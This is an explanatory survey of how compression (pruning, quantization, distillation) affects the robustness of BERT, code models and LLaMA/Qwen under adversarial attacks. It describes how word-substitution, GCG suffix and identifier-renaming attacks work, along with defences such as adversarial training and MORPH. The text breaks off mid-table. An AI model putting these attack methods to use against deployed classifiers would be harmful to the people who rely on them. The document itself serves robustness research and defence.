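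In language models, the effect of pruning on robustness also depends on whether the word embeddings are pruned. *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022) found that pruning could make multilingual models more robust to altered text if the embeddings stayed intact, but that pruning the embeddings as well sharply reduced performance on rare and unfamiliar input. Zheng et al., Xi et al. and Liu et al. all left BERT's embeddings unpruned, so their results don't show what would happen if the embeddings were pruned too.

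## BERT models from 340 million to 4 million parameters under the same attack

Most of the compressed models in the earlier experiments had six or twelve layers, which is too narrow a range to show how robustness changes with size. Rai, Pal and Awekar (2024) compared six models, from the 24-layer BERT-large to the two-layer BERT-tiny, in *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models*. They fine-tuned each one on IMDB's long film reviews and ran BERT-Attack on 1,000 test reviews.

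Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced this attack in *BERT-ATTACK*. It searches much as TextFooler does but takes its substitutes from a pre-trained BERT, which lists the K most likely words for each position. BERT processes the text without masking any words, which keeps its suggestions closer to the original words. For sentiment tasks, the attack removes known antonyms from these suggestions. In one example, changing "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" made a model classify a positive review as negative.

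The model that suggests words can differ from the model under attack. Rai and colleagues used BERT-base to suggest words against all six targets. Accuracies and attack success rates are in percent.

| Model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 340 | 94.4 | 56.4 | 40.3 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 110 | 91.3 | 22.0 | 75.9 |
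| DistilBERT | 6 | 66 | 92.2 | 34.4 | 62.7 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 41.7 | 90.7 | 31.4 | 65.4 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 11.3 | 88.9 | 24.6 | 72.3 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 4.4 | 85.1 | 11.0 | 87.1 |

Rai and colleagues conclude that compressed models are more vulnerable than the corresponding large models. BERT-large kept far more of its accuracy than any other model, but DistilBERT, BERT-medium and BERT-mini all scored higher under attack than the larger BERT-base. DistilBERT's lead of 12.4 points is about six standard errors with 1,000 reviews, so the choice of reviews can't explain it. BERT-mini's lead of 2.6 points could be chance. Without BERT-base, after-attack accuracy would fall steadily as the models got smaller.

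The scores are spread out because the attack was weak. Rai and colleagues set K to 3 instead of the usual 48. They describe K as the number of important words to replace, while in the original attack it is the number of suggestions per word. Under either definition, the lower K gives the attack far fewer options. With the full attack, Li and colleagues cut accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% for BERT-base and 12.4% for BERT-large. Scores that low would have hidden most differences between the models.

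### The model that suggests the words

BERT-base may have scored so low because its fine-tuned version started from the same weights that generated the substitute words. The attack therefore tried words that the target already associated with each position. BERT-mini learned its associations separately, so the substitutes may match them less closely. A poor match would matter more with three substitutes to choose from than with 48.

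This is the most likely explanation for the one model out of order, but the evidence for it is mixed. DistilBERT also inherited its starting weights from BERT-base, yet it resisted the attack better than any other model except BERT-large. In Li and colleagues' tests on IMDB, words from BERT-base fooled BERT-base on 87.5% of the reviews it had classified correctly, BERT-large on 87.4%, and an unrelated recurrent network on 88.6%. On MNLI, they fooled BERT-base more often than BERT-large (90.7% against 84.7%). These tests used the full attack, which succeeds so often that a small advantage would be hard to see.

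If the explanation is right, BERT-base's score is too low to compare with the others, and the 34-point gap between it and BERT-large overstates the effect of size. Otherwise, size does not predict robustness in the middle of the range. The table can't show which is true because the attack used only one model to suggest words.

Repeating the experiment with each of the six models suggesting substitute words would separate them, as would taking the substitutes from a fixed table of word vectors. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes an attack that can use either such a table or BERT. Under TextFooler, which also uses a table, DistilBERT scored slightly below BERT-base on MNLI.

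High confidence could also affect the comparison by inflating the larger models' scores, as it did in Raina and colleagues' tests. In *Compressed Models are NOT Trust-equivalent to Their Large Counterparts* (2025), Rai and Shelke fine-tuned five of these models, all except BERT-large, on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs like those in MNLI. BERT-base gave its answer a probability above 0.9 on 88% of test pairs, and BERT-tiny did so on about half. High confidence would not explain why BERT-base did worse than DistilBERT, however, and Rai and colleagues report no attack with rescaled confidence scores.

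### Only one of the smaller models is a distilled copy

BERT-base is not a compressed BERT-large. Google trained the two separately, with the same method and different numbers of layers.

Of the other small models, only DistilBERT was distilled from the original BERT, although Rai and colleagues describe them all that way. Google pre-trained BERT-medium, BERT-mini and BERT-tiny, which belong to its family of small BERTs, without a teacher. On the models' download page, *BERT Miniatures*, Google recommends adding a teacher during fine-tuning, but Rai and colleagues do not mention using one. In their later paper, Rai and Shelke call the three models a "hybrid" of a smaller architecture and distillation.

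The experiment therefore contains only one teacher-student pair, BERT-base and DistilBERT, and the student was more robust. DistilBERT scored only 3.0 points (about 1.4 standard errors) above BERT-medium, which has fewer parameters and was trained without a teacher. The table provides evidence mainly about the effect of model size, and little about whether compression harms robustness.

### How different are the models' errors?

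Rai and colleagues also asked whether small models make the same mistakes as large ones. They fine-tuned all six on SQuAD 2.0, in which a model must find the answer to a question in a passage or recognise that the passage has none. If A and B are the sets of questions that two models get wrong, their overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is 1 if two models make identical errors and 0 if they share none. The overlap with BERT-large was 0.53 for BERT-base, 0.42 for BERT-medium, 0.41 for DistilBERT, 0.32 for BERT-mini and 0.22 for BERT-tiny.

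The low figures for the smallest models partly reflect their lower accuracy. Suppose a large model gets 20% of the questions wrong and a small one gets 60% wrong. Even if the small model repeats all of the large model's errors, the overlap is only 20/60, or 0.33. However, Rai and colleagues found that BERT-large made some errors that each smaller model avoided, so the smaller models did not simply repeat all of its errors and add more.

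Some of the difference would also appear between two copies of the same model. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the same BERT-base on MNLI with different random seeds and found that the results differed on 8.5% of the examples, or 10.6% when the pre-training seeds differed too. If each copy is wrong on 16% of examples, and the 10.6% are all cases where one copy is right and the other wrong, then both copies are wrong on (32 − 10.6)/2 = 10.7% of examples. At least one is wrong on 21.3%, so the overlap is 10.7/21.3, or 0.50, slightly below the 0.53 between BERT-base and BERT-large. The tasks differ, but 0.53 is not evidence that the two sizes make unusually different errors.

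For a stricter test, Zhong and colleagues pre-trained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times. For every example, they compared how often BERT-mini and BERT-large were right, after averaging out the differences between fine-tuning runs. BERT-mini was ahead by at least 40 percentage points on 4.22% of MNLI examples. To estimate how many of these were due to chance, they repeated the comparison between two groups that each contained equal numbers of both sizes, which gave 0.35%. BERT-large is therefore worse on at least about 4% of examples, even though its overall accuracy is 10 points higher. Some of those examples had wrong or debatable labels, but others were labeled correctly.

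Rai and Shelke found that the models also rely on different words. They used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to an answer, to list the ten most influential words in each example. The overlap between BERT-base's list and a smaller model's averaged 0.56 to 0.67. Their comparison includes no second copy of BERT-base, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from size. They acknowledge that LIME can give unstable results.

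### Text from an unfamiliar source

Researchers can test the effect of size separately from compression and deliberate attack by giving models text from a source they weren't trained on. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this with several pairs of datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. When they trained on the short film reviews in SST-2 and tested on IMDB, BERT-base lost 4.4 points of accuracy and BERT-large lost 5.3. When they trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, both lost 4.3. BERT-large was more accurate throughout, but its losses were no smaller.

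RoBERTa-large, which is about the same size as BERT-large, lost only 2.8 and 3.4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this mainly to its larger and more varied pre-training data.

They also report that distillation can reduce robustness, but their figures for DistilBERT only weakly support this. The largest drop was on ReCoRD, a reading test made from news articles. DistilBERT trained on CNN articles scored 10.2 points lower on articles from the *Daily Mail*, compared with 6.6 points for BERT-base. When they trained the models on the *Daily Mail* and tested them on CNN, however, DistilBERT's score rose by 7.2 points and BERT-base's by 3.6. The *Daily Mail* questions are evidently harder, especially for DistilBERT.

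A better comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes only the training source. On the *Daily Mail* questions, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points, BERT-base 1.5 and BERT-large 1.4 when trained on CNN instead of the *Daily Mail*. On the CNN questions, they lost 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7 points when trained on the *Daily Mail* instead of CNN. Averaged over the two test sets, each model lost about 1.5 points.

Other tasks gave conflicting results. When trained on MNLI's telephone conversations and tested on letters, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points and BERT-base gained 0.9. But in 12 tests with restaurant reviews, where the models were trained on one cuisine and tested on another, DistilBERT gained 0.6 points on average and BERT-base lost 0.8.

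Low confidence was also a less reliable sign of unfamiliar text in DistilBERT than in BERT-base or BERT-large. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar examples, DistilBERT wrongly flagged 42.5% of the familiar ones, BERT-base 33.0% and BERT-large 30.5%. The figure for RoBERTa-large was 43.0%, so size doesn't explain this either.

### Small models and the overlap shortcut

On HANS, larger models were more accurate only above a certain size. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on MNLI, using a standard Hugging Face program and one of their own. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over at least three runs.

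| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
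| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 87.5 | 77.7 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points on MNLI but by only one or two on HANS, where it stayed close to 50%, the score a model would get by using the shortcuts alone. The six-layer models in Du and colleagues' experiments, including the same-size controls, also scored close to 50%. Comparing two small models could therefore fail to show a benefit of size that appears only in larger ones.

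Parameter count is a poor predictor of where that benefit begins. ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-mini but scored 69.2%, because it reuses one set of weights in all its layers. This reuse saves storage, but the model still does roughly as much computation as BERT-base. RoBERTa-base matched BERT-large with just over a third of its parameters.

Training also made a large difference at a fixed size. Changing the training program raised BERT-base's HANS score by 15 points but its MNLI score by only 0.3. The HANS gain is larger than the 8.6-point gap between BERT-base and DistilBERT in Du and colleagues' comparison. Bhargava and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they found that longer fine-tuning improved HANS scores while barely changing the larger models' MNLI accuracy.

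### From 8 million to 12 billion parameters

The widest test of size comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from two families as classifiers. The ten Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and shared the same pre-training data, which makes differences between them easier to attribute to size. The Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

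Howe and colleagues' main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for those tokens, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats, so the attacker needs access to the model's weights. Because the original text stays intact, the correct label is much less likely to change than in a word-substitution attack. For tasks whose design didn't guarantee that the label would stay the same, they checked a sample by hand. They also adjusted the number of attack steps for each task so that the success rates were not all close to 0% or 100%.

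On IMDB, the attack succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. This agrees with the advantage of BERT-large in Rai and colleagues' experiment, which used the same dataset. But other tasks gave different results:

- In spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.
- When the task was to decide which of two words is longer, size made no difference to Pythia.
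- Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size helped somewhat on IMDB and in judging which of two chatbot replies is less harmful. It didn't help in spam detection.

The results of more attack effort were much more regular. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, the data roughly followed

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ · κᵃ

where a and b depend on the model and task. Suppose a is 0.5 and the attack succeeds 10% of the time. With 100 times as much computation, the odds of success rise tenfold, from 1:9 to 10:9, and the success rate becomes 53%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra effort gained the attacker less, but not on every task.

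### What adversarial training changed

Training on attacked text improved robustness more reliably than increasing model size did. When Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on MNLI, after-attack accuracy was 7.9% for BERT-base and 13.2% for BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters. Fine-tuning BERT-base on attacked examples raised its after-attack accuracy to 23.1% and lowered its accuracy on clean data by only 0.5 points.

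Howe and colleagues repeated this kind of training in rounds. Each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, while clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

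Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more. Models that were more robust at the start stayed ahead, but their lead did not grow. Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5, which already had safety training, and found that the larger ones resisted attacks on harmful requests better. They suggest that larger models gain more from each safety training example.

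The training also protected the models against some attacks it had not included. Models of every size became more resistant to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. When the attacker inserted the tokens nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker inserted them at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

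Howe and colleagues found that the attacker still had the advantage at every model size they studied. If the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate with less than twice the previous effort. That advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that defence could take less computation than attack if the trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters.

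## Compressed models of source code under identifier-renaming attacks

It is unclear how many sentences altered by word-substitution attacks still deserve their original label. Source code allows a cleaner test because an attacker can alter the model's input by renaming identifiers, which are the names of variables, functions and parameters. Programmers choose these names for human readers, and they don't affect how the program runs.

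Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, used such attacks to compare pruning, quantization and distillation. They compressed three models: CodeBERT, an encoder with 125 million parameters; CodeGPT, which writes text one token at a time; and PLBART, which combines an encoder with a text generator. Each model had three tasks, all on Java code:

- **Clone detection** asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing.
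- **Vulnerability detection** asks whether a piece of code has a security flaw.
- **Code summarization** asks for a short description of what the code does.

### Why renaming is cleaner than swapping synonyms

Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, gives an example from a C program. These are two of its lines before renaming:

```c
void qemu_spice_display_init_common(SimpleSpiceDisplay *ssd) {
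    /* ... */
    ssd->mouse_x = -1;
```

and after:

```c
void initialize_spice_display_common(SimpleSpiceDisplay *display) {
    /* ... */
    display->mouse_x = -1;
```

Renaming a parameter or local variable everywhere it occurs can't change how a program behaves, as long as the new name isn't already in use there. If the original program has a security flaw, the renamed version has the same one. The original label therefore stays correct, and human judges don't need to check it.

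Some supposedly harmless edits fail this standard. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of defect detection tools in which many publicly shared code transformations changed the program's behaviour. Awal and colleagues' own illustration includes a doubtful edit, which renames `serialVersionUID` to `a56565`. Java looks for a field named exactly `serialVersionUID` when it reloads saved objects, so the edited program might fail to read old data. However, the change does not affect whether the code is vulnerable.

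The same attack renames `param` to `escapeHtml`, which suggests the program has already made the input safe. This might also mislead a hurried human reviewer. Names also matter in summarization, because they often give the best clue to what the code is for. The original summary is still true after the attack, but it may be much harder to work out from the code.

### Four ways to search for a harmful name

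An early attack, in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), used the model's gradients to find harmful edits. The four that Awal and colleagues chose need only the model's outputs:

- **ALERT** tries up to 30 replacements for each local identifier, using a greedy search and a genetic algorithm. It looks for names that would seem natural to a programmer. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced it, criticises replacements such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` for `buffer`.
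- **MHM** proposes renamings at random and accepts or rejects each one by a sampling rule, for up to 100 rounds.
- **WIR-Random** ranks identifiers by their influence on the model's confidence, much as TextFooler ranks words, then replaces them in that order with randomly chosen names.
- **BeamAttack** groups identifiers by the statements they appear in and gives priority to those most likely to fool the model. It is less likely than WIR-Random to get stuck on a poor early choice.

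Awal and colleagues attacked up to 4,000 test examples per task, leaving out those the model already got wrong and those with no identifiers to rename.

### The limit on lost accuracy

Awal and colleagues pruned between 20% and 60% of the weights after fine-tuning, without retraining, and quantized the weights to 8-bit integers or 8-bit floating-point numbers. For each method, they chose the version with the best trade-off between compression and performance, provided that performance dropped by at most 5% from the original. For CodeBERT, they pruned 45% of the weights for clone detection and 40% for the other tasks.

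The selected models lost at most three points of accuracy on the two detection tasks, but several appear to exceed the 5% limit on performance loss in summarization. Summarization was scored with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. Quantized CodeBERT fell from 18.8 to 14.8, a relative loss of 21%, and pruned PLBART fell from 17.7 to 13.7, a loss of 23%. These models meet the limit only if "5%" means five points on BLEU's 100-point scale, which would allow a model to lose more than a quarter of its score.

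An attack on a summary succeeds when BLEU-4 falls to zero, so a model that already writes poorer summaries starts with scores closer to zero. ALERT succeeded against 74.3% of quantized CodeBERT's summaries and 62.9% of the original's, but part of that gap may reflect the quantized model's lower quality before the attack.

### Results for the three kinds of compression

Awal and colleagues report that the compressed model had a lower attack success rate than the original in 12% of 36 comparisons for pruning, 22% of 36 for quantization and none of 8 for distillation. They distilled only CodeBERT, and only for the two detection tasks, because their distillation method, Compressor, works only on encoder models used for classification.

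The table gives attack success rates for CodeBERT in percent.

| Task and attack | Uncompressed | Pruned | Quantized | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, ALERT | 15.9 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 97.1 |
| Clones, BeamAttack | 20.5 | 21.1 | 8.2 | 95.3 |
| Clones, MHM | 24.1 | 35.5 | 33.4 | 95.1 |
| Clones, WIR-Random | 22.0 | 37.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |
| Vulnerabilities, ALERT | 7.6 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 56.9 |
| Vulnerabilities, BeamAttack | 7.0 | 15.8 | 44.1 | 55.0 |
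| Vulnerabilities, MHM | 47.6 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 83.8 |
| Vulnerabilities, WIR-Random | 40.9 | 58.2 | 44.1 | 72.2 |

On clone detection, the distilled model matched the original's clean accuracy of 96%, but only about 3% of its answers stayed correct under the ALERT attack, compared with 81% for the original.

The published figures for the uncompressed models are inconsistent. Seven of them are exactly 10 or 20 points higher in the pruning chart than in the quantization chart. For MHM on clone detection, for example, uncompressed CodeBERT has a rate of 34.1% in the pruning chart and 24.1% in the quantization chart. The table uses the lower figures, which also appear in the distillation chart.

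The win rates depend on which figures are right. With the higher figures, the quantized models would win 15 of their 36 comparisons (42%) instead of 8. With the lower figures, the pruned models would win 3 instead of 4, and one of those wins is doubtful because two charts give different results for the same pruned model. The distilled model loses every comparison with either set of figures.

### Quantized CodeBERT compared with quantized BERT

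Quantization cut the ALERT attack's success rate on clone detection from 15.9% to 9.7%. With nearly 4,000 attacked examples, the drop is about eight standard errors. The relative drop is close to the apparent gain in robustness that Xu and colleagues found for quantized BERT on MNLI.

Two of the explanations suggested for BERT don't fit here. Awal and colleagues attacked each model directly, so the gain can't come from examples built for another model. They also used validation data to set the activation scales in advance, so a program's rounding shouldn't depend on the other programs in the batch.

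The search may still have gone wrong. Successful ALERT attacks changed 10.2% of identifiers in the uncompressed model's inputs but only 2.1% in the quantized model's. If quantization had made the model harder to fool, successful attacks should have needed more changes. Instead, ALERT seems to have either succeeded after very few changes or failed. BeamAttack also averaged only 200 queries against the quantized model, compared with 867 against the pruned one, even though it failed more often against the quantized model. The evidence is mixed, however, because ALERT used more queries against the quantized model, as expected when more attacks fail.

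On vulnerability detection, quantization had the opposite effect on CodeBERT, raising ALERT's success rate against it from 7.6% to 37.4%. The rates for CodeGPT and PLBART changed by less than two points. Engineers therefore can't rely on 8-bit quantization for protection, even when the attack and the kind of model stay the same. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports an apparent robustness gain from quantization, but for code generation.

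### Distillation or extreme size reduction?

Awal and colleagues conclude that distillation produces the least robust models and that robustness declines as models shrink. Their experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size, because the only distilled model was also by far the smallest. CodeBERT takes up 476 megabytes, the quantized version 232 and the distilled one 22. Pruning only set weights to zero, so it did not shrink the file.

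Compressor is better known for producing 3-megabyte students. Awal and colleagues kept CodeBERT's full vocabulary, which made their student larger, at 22 megabytes. Most of that is probably a table of word vectors, so the layers that process the code must be very small.

Besides size and distillation, the models also seem to differ in pre-training. The pruned and quantized models kept CodeBERT's weights, except that pruning set some to zero and quantization rounded them. Compressor searches for a smaller architecture and trains it on the teacher's outputs, so the student, unlike DistilBERT, apparently doesn't inherit its teacher's pre-training.

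Their evidence for a trade-off between size and robustness is also weak. They excluded the pruned model because its file doesn't shrink, which left only two compressed sizes to compare, 22 and 232 megabytes. Those two models were made by different methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

A later experiment by the same team shows that small size alone doesn't explain the 97.1%. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, attacked a student of about 3 megabytes made with AVATAR, another method that searches for a small architecture. On clone detection, ALERT succeeded against this student 48.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for its teacher, CodeBERT. That is about half the success rate against the larger student from Compressor. The two students differ in architecture, vocabulary and training,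 so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

A same-size control is missing, although suitable models exist. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) trained student models of 0.6 million to 124 million parameters with and without a teacher, and the distilled ones performed better on tasks that included clone detection. Attacking both sets would show whether distillation helps or harms robustness at each size.

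### Harmless edits and MORPH

Panichella tested robustness by having ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite each program once, replacing the names of functions and parameters with synonyms or expanding abbreviations. Panichella then counted prediction flips, the cases where a model's prediction differed between the original and the renamed program. Every model was tested on the same renamed programs, with no search for harmful edits, so this is closer to an adversarial benchmark than to an attack.

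On clone detection, CodeBERT changed its answer on 32 of 4,000 examples, and its AVATAR student on 172 (4.3%), the most of any student on this task. Panichella bases the claim that distilled models are four times less robust on this 440% increase, which is the largest of four results. The increase was 155% for GraphCodeBERT, a variant that also learns how data moves between variables. On vulnerability detection, it was 11% for both models.

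The flip count also includes wrong answers that become right. A model that gave the same answer to every program would have no flips, so the count means little without clean accuracy.

Panichella's remedy, MORPH, makes flips one of the criteria for choosing a student. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) describes it as the state of the art. It works as follows:

1. It samples a varied set of student configurations. Each specifies 13 settings, such as the number of layers (1 to 12), the width of the hidden layers (16 to 256) and the size of the vocabulary (1,000 to 46,000).
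2. It distills a student for each configuration, using both original and renamed programs. For a renamed program x′, the target is the teacher's answer to the original x. Goldblum and colleagues did the same with altered images, and renaming, unlike word swaps, keeps this target valid.
3. It measures each student's accuracy and prediction flips on validation data, then fits two regression models that predict these scores from the configuration alone.
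4. An evolutionary search improves a population of 50 configurations over 100 generations. It has four goals: high accuracy, few flips, small size and little computation. It keeps the configurations for which no other is at least as good on all four and better on one, a set known as the Pareto front.
5. The engineer picks a configuration from this set, for example the one closest to 3 megabytes, and trains that student.

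With the predictions in step 3, the search takes about 3.5 seconds, while training every candidate would take an estimated 750 hours. RoSearch had to train and attack all of its candidates.

The table shows how many predictions flipped out of 4,000 clone examples and 2,732 vulnerability examples. The AVATAR and MORPH figures are medians over repeated runs. The AVATAR figures given earlier differ because they come from AVATAR's published models.

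| Model | CodeBERT, clones | CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | GraphCodeBERT, clones | GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 32 | 406 | 45 | 399 |
| Teacher trained on renamed code | 29 | 245 | 40 | 214 |
| AVATAR student, 3 MB | 129.5 | 444 | 123 | 423 |
| MORPH student, 3 MB | 34.5 | 326 | 53 | 284 |
| MORPH student, 6 MB | 20 | 275 | 24 | 191 |

MORPH's 3-megabyte students had 27% to 73% fewer prediction flips than AVATAR's. They were also six to seven points more accurate on clone detection, so they did not reduce flips by answering more uniformly. On vulnerability detection, both methods' students were 59% to 60% accurate, not far above guessing between two answers.

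The search accounts for only part of this difference, since MORPH's students also trained on renamed code and AVATAR's did not. When Panichella left out that extra data, flips rose to 405 and 385 on vulnerability detection, close to AVATAR's figures, but only to 46 and 60.5 on clone detection. For GraphCodeBERT, clone detection accuracy stayed near 94.5% without the extra data, well above AVATAR's 88.9%, so in that case the search itself seems to have produced a better student.

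### MORPH's students under direct attack

A student that handles ordinary renaming well can still fail when an attacker searches for the worst possible name. In their later experiment, Awal and colleagues attacked the published AVATAR and MORPH students directly. The table gives attack success rates under ALERT, in percent.

| Model and task | Teacher | AVATAR student | MORPH student |
|---|---|---|---|
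| CodeBERT, clones | 16.9 | 48.6 | 33.2 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 59.3 | 90.6 | 64.8 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clones | 15.6 | 29.9 | 35.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 79.6 | 79.5 | 86.1 |

For CodeBERT on clone detection, MORPH closed about half of the gap in attack success rate between the AVATAR student and the teacher, but nearly all of the gap in prediction flips. For GraphCodeBERT, MORPH's student was easier to attack than AVATAR's on both tasks. Across the ALERT, MHM and WIR-Random attacks, attacks succeeded less often against MORPH's students than against AVATAR's in 8 of 12 comparisons.

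Results were similar under CODA, an attack that also restructures the code. On clone detection, CODA succeeded against 30.6% of CodeBERT's correct answers, 66.9% of the AVATAR student's and 50.9% of the MORPH student's. Training on one harmless renaming per program therefore gave some protection against attacks that MORPH had not used, but less than one would expect from the flip counts.

Code also allows a defence with no close equivalent for ordinary text. Since names don't affect how a program runs, a defender can convert them to a standard form before passing the code to the model. *UNICODE* (2025) takes this general approach, so its defence doesn't depend on predicting which names an attacker will choose. If every local variable became a numbered placeholder, renaming those variables would no longer change the model's input, whatever the size of the model. However, the model would also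 lose the information in helpful names, which would matter most for summarization.

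## Compressed models with billions of parameters

Larger language models can answer a written prompt, so researchers can give them BERT's classification tasks without fine-tuning them first. The broadest comparison of compression methods for such models comes from von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*. They ran robustness tests on compressed versions of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, which have about eight and seven billion parameters. The methods work as follows:

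- **Wanda** removes the weights for which the weight's size multiplied by the typical size of its input is smallest.
- **SparseGPT** removes weights column by column and adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's output close to the original.
- **GPTQ** rounds weights to 4 bits column by column and adjusts those not yet rounded to make up for the error.
- **AWQ** also stores weights in 4 bits, but first rescales the ones that matter most to the output so that rounding harms them less.
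- **SmoothQuant** stores both weights and activations in 8 bits, after shifting some of the activations' extreme values into the weights.
- **Minitron** combines pruning with distillation. It removes half of the layers (Depth) or makes the layers narrower (Width), then trains what is left to match the original model.
- **Low-Rank Clone** shrinks the teacher's weight matrices gradually while it trains the smaller model to match the teacher.

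Von Rad and colleagues used Wanda and SparseGPT to remove half of the weights, either anywhere in a matrix or in a 2:4 pattern, which removes two of every four neighbouring weights. Graphics processors can skip the zeros in a 2:4 pattern, so this pattern raised LLaMA's speed from about 41,000 to 71,000 tokens per second, while scattered zeros gave almost no gain.

### AdvGLUE scores

The robustness tests include 912 examples from AdvGLUE. The table gives the AdvGLUE scores next to accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on which guessing would score 25%.

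| Method | LLaMA, MMLU | LLaMA, AdvGLUE | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 61.4 | 44.2 | 71.8 | 43.2 |
| Wanda, 50% | 40.6 | 35.0 | 67.0 | 40.6 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 54.3 | 37.6 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 48.3 | 40.9 | 66.7 | 43.6 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 39.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.2 | 46.6 | 70.8 | 42.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4 | 42.3 | 70.8 | 49.4 |
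| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 58.8 | 48.1 | 71.1 | 44.9 |
| Minitron-Depth | 60.9 | 40.1 | | |
| Minitron-Width | 58.0 | 36.4 | | |
| Low-Rank Clone | | | 64.5 | 42.9 |

The AdvGLUE score is not an accuracy. Von Rad and colleagues print its formula as the attack success rate minus the accuracy on altered text, which would make a higher score worse. Their overall robustness index treats a higher score as better, however. For LLaMA pruned to 50% by Wanda, the index is the average of two ratios to the uncompressed model, one for altered text and one for unfamiliar text:

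100 · ½ · (52.90/57.60 + 59.05/76.99) = 84.27

The pruned model's lower scores reduce its index, so the formula was probably meant to be

score = accuracy on altered text − attack success rate

This score depends heavily on clean accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 original sentences right, then gets 20 of those wrong after they are altered. Its accuracy on altered text is 60% and the attack success rate is 25%, so it scores 60 − 25 = 35. A weaker model that gets 60 right and loses 15 has the same attack success rate but scores only 45 − 25 = 20. But a model that always gave the same label on a balanced two-label task would never change its answers, so it would score 50, which is higher than uncompressed LLaMA's score.

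With 912 examples, the sampling error is up to about 3 points for one score and 4 points for the difference between two models. By that estimate, none of the quantized models differs clearly from its original. GPTQ produced the largest gain, raising Qwen's score by 6 points, but it lowered LLaMA's by 2.

Pruning did more damage to LLaMA. Wanda's 2:4 version lost 23 points, but it did little better than guessing on MMLU, so much of its low score probably reflects a general loss of ability. By contrast, Minitron-Width kept 94% of LLaMA's MMLU accuracy but only 82% of its AdvGLUE score, a loss of 8 points, which is just under two standard errors.

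Another test, AdvInstruction from *TrustLLM* (2024), hardly distinguishes the models. It adds typos, synonyms, links or formatting symbols to an instruction and measures how similar the model's answer is to its answer without them. Every version of LLaMA scored between 70.3 and 71.0, including the one that Wanda had nearly ruined, because the score measures whether answers are consistent, not whether they are correct.

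### Text unlike the training data

Von Rad and colleagues also used three TrustLLM tests of unfamiliar input. ToolE measures how often a model declines requests it cannot carry out, such as finding someone's latest post. Flipkart contains product reviews to classify, and DDXPlus contains medical cases to diagnose. The table gives the results for LLaMA in percent.

| Method | ToolE, refusals | Flipkart, F1 | DDXPlus, F1 |
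|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 68.5 | 92.2 | 79.5 |
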